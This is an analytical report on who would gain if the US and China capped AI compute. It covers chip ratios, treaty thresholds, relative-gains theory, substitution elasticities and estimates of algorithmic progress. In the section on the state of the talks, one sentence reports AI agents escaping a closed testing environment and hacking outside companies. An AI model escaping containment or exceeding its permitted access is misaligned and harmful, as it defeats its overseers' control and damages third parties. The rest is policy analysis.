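# Who Gains When AI Compute Is Capped: US–China Rivalry over Algorithms, Researchers, Data and Electricity

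## Why a limit on compute raises the question of who is ahead in everything else

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power that countries or companies may use to develop and run artificial intelligence. The United States and China build nearly all of the most advanced AI systems, and supporters see a cap as a way for the two countries to slow the technology down together if it becomes too dangerous. Proposals tend to start with chips because they are physical goods that inspectors can in principle count. As of December 2026, the two countries had not agreed to a cap.

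Two rivals that both kept to an agreed cap on chips could still compete by finding training methods that get more out of each chip, hiring more researchers, gathering better data or building cheaper power plants. So a government weighing the deal has to ask who would pull ahead once the number of chips stops growing. The American lead in chips is large, so the view that the answer depends mainly on these other factors, and much less on how many chips each side starts with, needs testing.

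### What goes into a model

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run AI. It depends on the number of specialised chips, how fast they are and how many hours they run. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a chip, such as a multiplication. Engineers measure a training run in total FLOP and hardware in FLOP per second, much as drivers measure a trip in kilometres and a car's speed in kilometres per hour.

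A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text (a "token", roughly a short word) over and over and adjusting its internal numbers, its parameters, after each mistake. Each parameter costs about two operations per token to make the prediction and about four more to work out the correction. That gives a common rule of thumb:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a hypothetical but realistic model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a reference, has a theoretical peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieves perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 10,000 of them would finish the run in about 17 days. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, had 200,000 chips, $7 billion of hardware and a power requirement of 300 megawatts,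 or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 10,000 H100s would draw 15 megawatts throughout the run.

Suppose a cap fixes compute at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A free input is anything that improves the model and that the cap does not limit. The four free inputs work in quite different ways.

Better algorithms raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If a new method doubles it, the same run yields what previously took 12 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Analysts call this product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency "effective compute". Better data can do something similar. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, which does about as well on several benchmarks thanks to careful pruning, deduplication and selection of its training data. (Several benchmarks is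 not all of them, and a small model may still lag elsewhere.)

Researchers find better methods, but they need chips to test them. This use of compute is easy to overlook because public discussion focuses on the one big training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the other half for serving users. A cap that reduced the research and training half would make each researcher less productive, unless good judgment about which experiments to run became more valuable at the same time.

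Electricity only keeps the chips running. With the number of chips fixed, a second power plant adds nothing once the first one suffices.

Economists call an input that can replace compute a substitute, and one that is useful only with compute a complement. A cap makes substitutes more valuable and can make complements less valuable. One country's advantage in either kind of input may also pass to the other. Methods spread between the countries through publication, hiring, copying and theft (diffusion), and a developer can train a model on the outputs of a rival's model (distillation).

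### How large the American lead in compute is

The best-documented figure for the compute ratio in 2026, meaning US compute divided by China's, is about 7 to 1. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, used customs records and estimates of Chinese production to work out where chips end up. Its October update, listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*, puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Writing in November in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang also gives a factor of roughly seven. In April, *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) had put the ratio higher, between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1.

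Much of the disagreement over the size of the US lead comes from whether compute is counted by owner or by location. A data centre that Microsoft runs in Ireland is American by ownership and Irish by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts by ownership and finds that at the end of 2025 five US companies held over 70% of the world's AI compute, while all Chinese companies together held just over 5%. Dividing the first share by the second gives a ratio of nearly 14 to 1, about twice Epoch AI's ratio by location.

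The ownership count leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. (An H100-equivalent is a chip's peak speed divided by that of an H100.) The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all Chinese compute. If the world total is about 20 million H100-equivalents, counting those 660,000 as Chinese lowers the ownership ratio from 14 to 1 to about 8 to 1.

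Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to add up everything that Chinese developers can use, wherever it stands and however they came by it:

| Source of Chinese compute | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
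| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The total is about 2.8 million, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. The United States has about 15 million (three quarters of the world total, by an earlier Epoch estimate), a ratio of little more than 5 to 1. Without the rented chips, the ratio is about 8 to 1. The rented chips are the largest item in the table and also the least certain. ChinaTalk doubts that developers can use them for large training runs, because they are too far away. That seems a weak reason, since a developer can rent a whole cluster in one place and send the job there.

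The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, so about 70% of the stock is less than a year old and last year's ratio between the two countries is soon out of date. Recent additions favour the United States even more than the older stock does. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's October data, puts the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026. According to the same report, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips.

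Even a careful count can be badly wrong. Phillips-Robins and Tan point out that the Trump administration expected Huawei, China's main chip designer, to be able to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis expected about 800,000. Such counts already matter for policy. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wants the government to approve chip exports to China only while American data-centre compute is at least ten times China's. Under that rule, sales would have to stop if compute is counted by location, but could continue if it is counted by ownership.

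About 7 to 1 is a fair working figure for the US lead over China in chips inside each country, though 5 to 1 or 12 to 1 would be defensible under other counting rules. Without a cap, the gap will probably widen. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

What a cap does to the ratio depends on its terms. A ceiling of 5 million H100-equivalents for each country would be a binding cap for the United States, meaning one set below what it would otherwise use, and would not touch China for some time. A freeze at present levels would bind both and keep the ratio near 7 to 1. The free inputs then enter by multiplication:

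ratio of effective compute = compute ratio × ratio of algorithmic efficiency

The claim that uncapped inputs matter most is much more plausible under some caps than others. If both countries have reached the same ceiling, they have equal compute, and even a small advantage in methods decides who leads. If the cap instead freezes a 7 to 1 US lead in compute, Chinese developers would need methods seven times as efficient just to catch up.

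### Why a state might refuse a deal that makes it safer

A cap that would leave both countries better off than an unrestrained race can still fail if one of them expects the other to gain more from it. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains, meaning how much a state gains compared with its rival.

Joseph Grieco gave the idea a simple form in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). A state that gains V from a deal, while its partner gains W, values the deal at

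U = V − k(W − V)

where k measures how much the state minds falling behind. Say a cap is worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China, in made-up units. The American value is 3 − 2k, so Washington refuses once k exceeds 1.5, even though refusing costs it a gain of 3. More generally a state accepts as long as the gap W − V is smaller than V/k. Grieco expected k to be high between long-standing adversaries, on matters of security, and where a state can easily turn its gains into power. AI between the United States and China fits all of that rather well. But the formula also shows what could rescue a cap. If both governments came to think that unrestrained AI might be catastrophic, V would rise for both and each could put up with a bigger gap.

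Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) argued that concern over relative gains hinders cooperation most when there are only two states. If each rival cares only about its lead over the other, every gain for one is a loss for the other, and they have nothing to bargain about. With more states, the concern shrinks fast, because two that cooperate can both gain on the rest. That helps little with a compute cap, because the United States and China hold more than 80% of the compute by Epoch's location count, which is close to Snidal's two-state case, and countries outside the cap could gain on the signatories by continuing to add chips.

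Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) explains why states might care about relative gains. In his model, states care only about what they themselves end up with, but they are wary of uneven gains because a state that gains more may be able to use its advantage to attack later. Cooperation breaks down when the expected losses from war are low enough to make fighting worthwhile, but if they are so high that neither side would start a war, an uneven deal does little harm and both can accept it.

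Powell's version seems the most useful for AI because it turns a vague worry into a question that can be examined. Nuclear weapons make open war between the two countries enormously destructive, which should reduce the fear of an uneven cap. A lead in AI that allowed cheap and crippling cyberattacks would revive that fear. People who disagree about how decisive an AI lead would be will therefore disagree about whether an uneven cap is tolerable, even if they agree on every number in the previous section.

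### Where the talks stand

Pressure for some kind of restraint grew quickly in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Senior executives were among the signatories (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The number of signatories later passed 1,300, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

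The letter asks the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI systems that do AI research. It does not ask for a compute cap. The think tank IFP calls the term "pacing" vague and would prefer a conditional version, in which developers move chips and staff away from the riskiest automated research once it crosses a set threshold. In the same report, IFP prepares for a joint slowdown and tries to ensure that the United States enters it ahead. Two of its 23 recommendations concern cooperation with other countries, and seven concern extending the American lead, including through tighter chip controls, action against distillation and more electricity.

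Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in the AI talks with China, said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Bessent worries that one side would stop while the other carried on, and a cap with good inspection could address that. Grieco's worry about relative gains would remain even if both sides kept every promise.

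Before the September talks, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took as a statement of Beijing's conditions. It called for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition", and for proof that any rules would bind American companies equally. These demands seem to reflect a suspicion that the United States would use safety limits to hold China back.

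During Xi Jinping's state visit in late September, the US and China agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. However, Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define what counts as an incident. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said the dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

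Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they also agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how this would work.

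None of these meetings produced a cap on compute. Washington tightened its chip export restrictions just before the Shenzhen summit, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed AI chips among the disputes that the two leaders left unsettled. On 2 December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) still described two options for Washington, a transactional approach to China or much firmer enforcement of the controls, but called a middle path more likely than either.

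## Establish what the cap counts and what it leaves free

If Washington and Beijing negotiated a cap, they would have to agree on what to count. They could count the size of one training run, the number of chips in a country, the size of a data centre or the share of its chips that a company uses for research. The two countries could still compete on whatever the cap does not count, so the choice of measure would largely determine who gains.

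American export controls illustrate this, although they bind only one side. They restrict sales to China of chips above certain performance thresholds. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, the controls depend on officials stopping Chinese buyers from renting equivalent chips through the cloud or combining many weaker ones, but provide no way to do either. Chinese developers have used both gaps, renting chips and relying on weaker Chinese-made ones.

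### Thresholds in existing proposals

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out the text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and smaller runs would need no permission. Models that already exist could receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training, known as post-training. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to stand in a registered facility that inspectors can visit. (The draft also bans much AI research,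 which goes well beyond a compute cap.)

The reasons for these numbers are fairly practical. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was still close to the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban starts at a third of that, 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves some margin for better algorithms. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded, but a limit on post-training can prevent large upgrades to them. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week at full speed on 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in total, so a hobbyist wouldn't do one by accident.

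The limits on runs and on clusters also support each other. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so an unregistered cluster could hardly break the ban by itself. To stop people from splitting a big cluster into small ones, the draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, exchange data faster than 25 gigabits per second or work on the same job.

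Other proposals are much looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that only four give numbers. Besides the MIRI draft, these are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025.

| Proposal | Bans runs above (FLOP) | Licenses or monitors runs above (FLOP) | Bans clusters above | Licenses or monitors clusters above |
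|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ | 10²² | – | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ FLOP per second (100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (1,000 H100s) |

Bans on training runs range from 10²⁴ FLOP at the strictest to 10²⁷ at the loosest, and the threshold affects which country's developers a ban restricts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and the compute behind the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ takes about 17 months. A ban at 10²⁷ would therefore restrict the largest American developers first and might not affect Chinese ones for some time, while a ban at 10²⁴ would restrict the leading developers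 in both countries at once.

A cap's FLOP limit can also overstate how much training the cap allows. Miotti and colleagues allow runs of up to 10²⁷ FLOP but no cluster above about 10,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster of that size would perform little more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a year and take nearly eight years to reach 10²⁷, so the cluster limit would bind first. Aguirre's cluster limit is ten times higher and would let a developer reach 10²⁷ FLOP in under ten months.

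A fixed threshold also becomes less strict over time. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now will train a model that would take 27 times as much compute today. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds, and that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately, for thirty days, if delay would be a security risk. After that, the United States and China each have a veto, so every reduction could reopen the argument over who gains.

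### What each kind of cap leaves open

The table gives a rough verdict on each form of cap, taking the American lead in chips as about 7 to 1.

| What the cap counts | What stays free besides algorithms, data and researchers | Which country that suits |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per training run | Number of runs, experiments, serving users | China on the size of models, the United States on everything else that chips can do |
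| Total chips, with the same ceiling for both | How each country uses its chips | China, which can grow up to the ceiling |
| Total chips, frozen at the present ratio | How each country uses its chips | The United States |
| Size of a cluster | Number of clusters and the links between them | China if linked clusters train badly, the United States if they train well |
| Share of compute spent on research | Total number of chips | The United States |
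| Electrical power | Computing power per watt | The United States |

A limit on the size of training runs looks like the best deal for China, because it would bring the two countries level on the largest new model that either may train. Scher and colleagues openly list the loss of the American lead among the costs of their agreement. But a limit on run size alone leaves the number of runs free. A company with a million H100s could complete about 35 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP a day, and a rival with a seventh as many chips could complete about five. The larger company could try out far more ideas at full size. (Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would have to approve each of these runs, so this advantage belongs to a simpler agreement without that rule.)

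The larger company could also use its spare chips to generate artificial training data, or to let its models work longer on each answer, which improves results without further training. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart noted that countries might later have to focus on post-training or inference (running models). The more progress comes from these uses of chips, the less a limit on run size would help China.

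The effect of a limit on total chips depends heavily on whether negotiators count chips or computing power. By Epoch AI's October figures, the average chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. If negotiators counted chips, chip quality would be unrestricted, and the country with access to Nvidia's best would gain. Counting in H100-equivalents would remove that advantage. Two of the eight proposals, the MIRI draft and the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would also cap chip production. A complete halt to production would keep the ratio near its present level for as long as the chips last. That would strongly favor the United States, and China would probably be hard to persuade.

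A limit on cluster size works only if developers cannot join clusters together. Scher and Thiergart worry that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out one large training run over a network. They propose limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links and an external link that is fast enough to send text to users but too slow for the updates that chips must exchange during training. If this works, both countries face the same limit on the size of a single run, although the one with more chips can still do more runs at once. Otherwise, the cluster limit does little, and the size of a run depends on the total number of chips.

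Some compute will escape the cap because nobody can find it. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, while 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre shipping container with no unusual cooling equipment outside. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. A very low cap therefore favours whichever government is better at hiding small data centres, and each will suspect the other of doing so.

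Limits on research use are newer. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, proposes requiring American companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research. The remaining 5% would go to improving the models, including training. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast interview lists a milder version, with 80% for customers and 20% for research and development. These proposals are for domestic rules, but the AI Futures Project recommends broadly similar ones for an international agreement.

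If both countries adopted the same percentages, the American lead in research compute would stay at 7 to 1, though both would use less. The cap also wouldn't limit the total number of chips. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training, so a 5% limit would mean a tenfold cut. But if a company's stock of chips grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has, 5% of the larger stock would match the old research budget after about two years. This favors the country that can add chips faster. China would benefit from the rule that companies publish most of their safety research, including code, because its developers could use the methods for free. The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold code that reveals a model's architecture.

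None of the thresholds that Koopmanschap and Barten list is measured in megawatts. The proposals use electricity records to find hidden data centres, since 1,000 H100s draw roughly one megawatt. A cap on electricity would not limit computing power per watt, which would favour the United States because Nvidia's chips are more efficient than Huawei's.

### Substitutes and complements

A compute cap is a form of rationing, so the economics of rationing can precisely describe how the cap affects substitutes and complements for compute.

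*The theory of household behaviour under rationing* (Neary and Roberts, 1980) bases its analysis on "virtual" prices. *Rationnement dans les systèmes de demande* (Barten and Bettendorf, 1995) defines these as the prices at which someone free to buy any amount would choose exactly the ration. Suppose a company rents 10,000 chips at $2 an hour, and a cap then limits it to 6,000. If it would have chosen to rent 6,000 at $5 an hour without a cap, its virtual price is $5. It should be willing to pay up to $5 for anything that saves an hour of chip time, such as an engineer who makes the training code faster. The cap therefore works much like a steep tax on compute, but raises no revenue.

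A cap raises the virtual price of compute only for a country that it binds. If both countries had the same cap and only the United States had reached it, the cap would push American companies to economise on compute but would not change Chinese companies' incentives. Chinese developers already have some practice at economising, however, because export controls have limited their access to chips since 2022.

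How well one input replaces another depends on the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. If compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to researchers, a developer that keeps its costs as low as possible will reduce its compute per researcher by σ%. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for research output:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

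K is experiment compute, L is the number of researchers and γ is the weight of compute. Compute and researchers are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is 0, they work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how strongly the companies shifted towards chips as chips became much cheaper relative to salaries. Their basic model gives σ = 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. Their other model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, so it counts how many such experiments a company can run. It gives σ = −0.10, statistically no different from zero, which makes compute and researchers almost perfect complements.

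The data can't show which estimate is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu, lacking better figures, assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much compute on research as on training. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate in particular. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a value in between, 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but its model covers the compute that runs AI systems as researchers and leaves out the compute used for experiments.

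The disagreement matters a lot for a cap. Suppose that compute and researchers start out equally important, so that 1% more of either adds 0.5% to research output, and that a cap then cuts experiment compute tenfold. The formula gives the following:

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in research output from 1% more researchers, after the cut | Rise in the virtual price of compute relative to researchers |
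|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.80% | 2.4-fold |
| 1 | 0.50% | 10-fold |
| 0.61 | 0.19% | 44-fold |
| Close to 0 | Close to 0 | Practically unlimited |

Research output falls in every row, but the value of having more researchers depends on σ. If two countries face the same cap and one has 20% more researchers, it produces about 16% more research when σ is 2.58 but only about 3% more when σ is 0.61. When σ is near zero, the extra researchers add almost nothing because they have no spare chips to test their ideas on.

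If researchers need experiments close to full size, a cap on research compute reduces how many they can run. A cap on the size of training runs instead makes full-size experiments smaller, so the same chips can run more of them.

Algorithms, researchers, data and electricity are not all substitutes for compute, so adding up each country's advantages in them, a common mistake, does not show who gains from a cap. Better algorithms are a substitute almost by definition, and so is better-chosen data. Training on more data, however, uses more compute. A training run takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so a developer at the cap that doubles its training text has to halve the size of its model. Estimates differ on whether researchers are substitutes or complements. Electricity is a pure complement, so additional electricity can become worthless under a cap. A country could therefore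 lead on electricity and researchers and still gain little from a cap.

### Turning a compute ratio into time

The formula for effective compute is:

E = A × C

C is physical compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Whitfill and Wu, like Tadepalli, apply the idea to compute that runs models, while most discussion of caps concerns training.

The formula can turn a lead in chips into a lead in time. Suppose a freeze holds American compute at seven times China's, both countries start with equally good methods, and efficiency in both grows by a factor g each year. China then reaches America's present effective compute once its efficiency has grown sevenfold, which takes t years:

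gᵗ = 7, so t = ln 7 / ln g

The United States keeps improving in the meantime, so China stays t years behind. *The Closing Window* cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The table also gives results for compute ratios of 5 to 1 and 12 to 1, since both are defensible under other ways of counting.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Lead at 5 to 1 | Lead at 7 to 1 | Lead at 12 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
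| 3-fold a year | 1.5 years | 1.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 10-fold a year | 8 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| 60-fold a year | 5 months | 6 months | 7 months |

This arithmetic is illustrative, not a forecast, but it suggests that the rate of algorithmic progress matters more than the exact compute ratio. Raising the ratio from 5:1 to 12:1 lengthens the lead by about half, while raising algorithmic progress from threefold to sixtyfold a year shortens it by almost three quarters. A shorter lead may not be a smaller advantage, though. Six months at sixtyfold progress produces the same sevenfold gap in effective compute as 1.8 years at threefold progress, so a government that fears what a rival could do with that gap would have little reason to find the shorter lead reassuring.

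The assumption that both sides start with equally good methods is doubtful. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. That is the extreme case and does not compare the two countries, but it is far larger than the 7-to-1 compute ratio. If Chinese methods were on average twice as efficient as American ones, the effective ratio would fall to 3.5 to 1, and the lead would fall to 1.1 years at threefold progress a year.

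Methods also spread from one country to the other, which the arithmetic ignores. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in capabilities at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need longer, roughly a year, to catch up if American companies stopped, because it would lose American models to distil and American algorithms to use. Both figures are well below 1.8 years. Copying, progress faster than threefold, or more efficient Chinese methods could explain the difference, but we can't tell which from the lead alone.

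There is good evidence against the most important assumption, that efficiency gains work equally well at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with different methods and compared how much compute each needed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Most of the other changes they tested helped about equally at every size, but together cut compute by less than a factor of ten. When they extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, two changes that help more at larger scale accounted for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, because the models had at most 29 million parameters. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary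 Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) also reports methods whose advantage over ordinary transformers increases with scale.

Algorithmic gains that grow with scale would favour the United States under a freeze at 7 to 1. If a new method made the smaller country's training three times as efficient and the larger country's six times, the ratio of effective compute would double to 14 to 1. At threefold progress a year, the lead would grow from 1.8 to 2.4 years. In the extreme case, only gains that are independent of scale would help China catch up. Tadepalli puts these at about 9% a year, and at that rate a 7 to 1 lead equals 22 years of progress. That is surely too pessimistic for China, since a new design can also help substantially at a fixed size, as the transformer did.

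If both countries had the same compute cap, gains that depend on scale would give neither an advantage. Both would progress more slowly than historical rates suggest, because part of the past improvement came from applying better methods to increasing amounts of compute.

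## Estimate how far better algorithms can replace compute

With the chip ratio frozen at 7 to 1, the American lead lasts 1.8 years if algorithmic efficiency triples every year and about six months if it grows sixtyfold a year. Researchers have published both rates, so a government that wants to know who gains from a cap needs to judge which is more accurate. Both durations also assume that the cap doesn't affect the rate, but a cap that limits experiments could slow the algorithmic progress meant to make up for the missing chips.

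### Why estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it by comparing models. If a 2025 model performs as well as a 2023 model but took a hundredth of the compute to train, efficiency has grown tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to make this comparison across many models. Some researchers pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and fit a line through them. Others assume a formula that links capability to compute and release date, and fit it to the data.

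Epoch AI's collection of studies includes two by Ho and colleagues (2024 and 2025) and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025). The 60× figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

| Estimate | Growth in efficiency per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
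| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-, 10- or 20-fold, depending on the method | 2 to 400 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 16- or 60-fold, depending on the averaging | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

(The ranges aren't strictly comparable. The last two are 80% intervals, and most of the others are 95% intervals.)

The 60-fold figure is uncertain. The post draws a separate line for each capability level, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median line gives a 16-fold gain a year, while an average of the lines, weighted by the author's judgment, gives 60-fold. The author expected about 20-fold for the following year. Each line uses only a handful of models, which can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from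 that pair alone would give a fivefold gain per month, or more than 200 million-fold a year.

For the formulas in one of their studies, Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is false. According to Epoch AI, correcting this could reduce the estimated rate of algorithmic progress by as much as a factor of nine.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The threefold estimate by Ho and colleagues covers 2012 to 2023 and only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The higher estimates include some of the gains from later stages, especially from training models to reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a one-off gain of about tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. Benchmark scores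 also make newer models look better than they are if developers train with those benchmarks in mind.

The 60-fold estimate is for "catch-up", meaning the compute needed to reach a level that somebody has already reached. A follower knows that the goal is attainable, can read about some of the methods and can train on the leader's outputs. This last technique, called distillation, reduces the compute needed to match an existing model but does not by itself help anyone go beyond it. For estimating the effects of a cap, the catch-up rate therefore suits a Chinese developer chasing an American one, while the leader probably improves more slowly on fixed compute.

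One independent check compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took about as much compute to train in 2020. The newer model does far better on a broad knowledge test, and Epoch AI converts the difference to an efficiency gain of between twofold and fivefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two more estimates that are not in the table. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold in 2025, and *Price of Progress* estimated about threefold from the prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Threefold to tenfold a year seems a fair working range for the leaders. Sixtyfold is hard to rule out for a follower over a short period, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty.

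### Gains that need scale

Even a tenfold efficiency gain each year is hard to reconcile with the changes developers have made. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

Better data explains part of the gain in training efficiency. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or only about 1.9-fold a year. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards.

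Much of the rest may come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale between 2012 and 2023, while Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over the same years. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 2023 levels of compute, they got a 3,360-fold gain. On this view, part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress came from the growth in training compute, which rose about fourfold a year.

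They also show that the measured rate depends on the design used for comparison. In a mixture-of-experts model, only part of the network works on each token. The efficiency of a series of ever larger models of this kind appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with the LSTM, the old design, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer at every size.

An extreme version fits in one line. In place of the usual product of algorithmic quality A and training compute T, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers this formula for capability C:

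C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T are both 100, so that C is 10,000. Under the usual formula, doubling A doubles C. Under the alternative, doubling A leaves C unchanged, because the developer lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. A cap would then stop algorithmic progress from raising capability.

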